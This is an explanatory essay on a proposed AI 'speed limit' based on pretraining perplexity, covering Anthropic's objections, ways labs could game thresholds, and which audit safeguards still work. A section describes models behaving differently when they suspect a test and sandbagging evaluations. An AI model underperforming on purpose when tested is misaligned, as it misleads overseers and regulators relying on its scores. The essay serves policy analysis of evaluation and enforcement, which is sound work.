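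Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Two Chinese reports, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and 慢速开箱's *Anthropic和OpenAI吵AI限速的事，本质上是在争啥呢？* (2026), give Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

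| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Outsiders can't recalculate those scores, because the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks. But the public index it is based on shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o scored 128.8 (Epoch AI) and o3 scored 146.8 (Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). That 18-point gap is almost as large as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

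These four models date from a period when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving. Mowshowitz noticed little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Perplexity may therefore follow capability more closely now than Kaplan's examples suggest, though those examples do show that a model can become far more capable while its loss stays almost the same.

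Kaplan's next objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z.

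Making the model overconfident would be less obvious. Suppose a model chooses between two options, gives its choice a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. If the lab adjusts it to give the same choices a probability of 99%, its log-perplexity rises to 0.93. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on confidence. An auditor could easily undo this adjustment. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that might have an honest purpose, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training goal other than predicting the next token.

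Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task draws effort away from others, and a limit on one kind of training could likewise move effort to another. The amount depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve models without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues say this is unclear, but they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for labs to build a superhuman AI researcher.

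Neither company is a neutral judge. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, and the one from November has a much lower loss than earlier models (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). A limit near present levels could therefore affect Anthropic soon. OpenAI's graph also includes an unreleased model.

### One limit or several?

Kaplan would track three measures besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on the share of its research that AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also says that AI's share of development work and progress in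 monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

If a rule averages several measures, a lab can offset a high score on one with a low score on another. If crossing any single threshold triggers the limit, the lab has to keep every score down, which is harder to do dishonestly. But that rule would also produce more false alarms. With four independent measures, each with a 5% chance of wrongly crossing its threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

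Larsen and colleagues raised some of the same objections as Kaplan two days earlier, but still favoured a perplexity limit. They see the gains from reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits. This is reasonable, since Kaplan's figures show that a perplexity limit would be incomplete but not that it would do nothing. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Somebody could steal those methods, or a lab could use them all at once when the limit ended. They also want a third party to decide whether a lab has crossed the limit, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

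Limits on computing power have weaknesses too. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. A lab that finds more efficient methods can stay below such a limit without deception.

### What hospitals did near a threshold

A provider facing a threshold only has to meet it, unlike a lab competing for first place. English hospitals could meet waiting-time targets by suspending patients from the list, and transplant programmes could protect their survival rates by refusing risky cases. A nursing home avoided recording a day without a registered nurse if one worked for just an hour.

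Hospitals can also report fewer infections by ordering fewer blood cultures. A lab could similarly understate its model's abilities by skipping a difficult test, or by giving the model too little time and poor tools. An auditor who checked only the submitted results would find nothing wrong. The rule would have to specify which tests a lab must run and how hard it must try to get the model to perform well.

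Institutions may also relabel what they do to stay within a limit. Some hospitals placed patients who came back under observation instead of admitting them, so they didn't count as readmissions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable. They expect labs to redescribe such work to avoid the restriction, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A broad definition makes evasion harder, but it could also discourage safety research that resembles capabilities work.

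Researchers could detect the rush before England's four-hour deadline because they had records of so many patients. A few labs release a few models a year, so two models scoring just below a limit would be weak evidence of gaming. Still, waits in England became shorter despite the gaming, and a limit that labs partly evade could still slow them down.

### Models that suspect a test

A lab can report a misleadingly low score without meaning to if the model behaves differently when tested. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki predicts that models will become even more aware of when developers are testing or training them. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

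Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of tasks when it classifies them as ordinary work, but only 40% when it classifies them as a likely safety test. If the limit were 50%, the model would score above or below it depending on how the evaluator described the tasks. The lab could report the 40% in good faith, and an auditor looking for deception by the lab's staff would find none.

Labs usually calculate perplexity before reinforcement learning, from the probabilities a model gives to existing text. A model is probably less likely to sandbag it than the later tests Kaplan wants to add, which require the model to carry out tasks. This is a good reason to keep perplexity as one of the measures, even though a lab can still manipulate it.

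### Which safeguards still work?

A high score is fairly good evidence that a model can do something, as long as it hasn't seen the answers or exploited the scoring, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. Several leaderboard safeguards are therefore less useful for enforcing a limit.

| Safeguard | Does it work against sandbagging? |
|---|---|
| Secret questions | Hardly, since a lab or model can fail questions it has never seen. Hiding the fact that a test is taking place would help more |
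| Publishing every run | Yes. It exposes a lab that picks its lowest score, just as it exposes one that picks its highest |
| Independent retesting | Yes, if the evaluator gets access before the limit applies and can bring out the model's full ability |
| Proof that the tested and released models are identical | Partly. It catches a switch, but not a test at low effort |
| Tune-before-test | Probably. Extra practice may bring out abilities that the lab or the model has hidden |
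| Mean win rate | No. A limit depends on what a model can do, not on how many rivals it beats |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | No. It can only lower scores, which is what a sandbagging lab wants |

Unlike a leaderboard, a score that sets a limit may give a lab a reason to understate its model's ability. But a lab that tells regulators its model is weak still has to persuade customers that it is good, so an auditor can compare its safety documents with its advertising and ask it to explain any large gap. This check doesn't work for perplexity, because customers have little reason to care about it, or for models that a lab uses only internally.

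For those models, an auditor needs access to the lab itself. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to uncover hidden abilities. METR had that kind of access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If a limit depended on such evidence, each lab would have to comply without seeing proof that its rivals were complying too.
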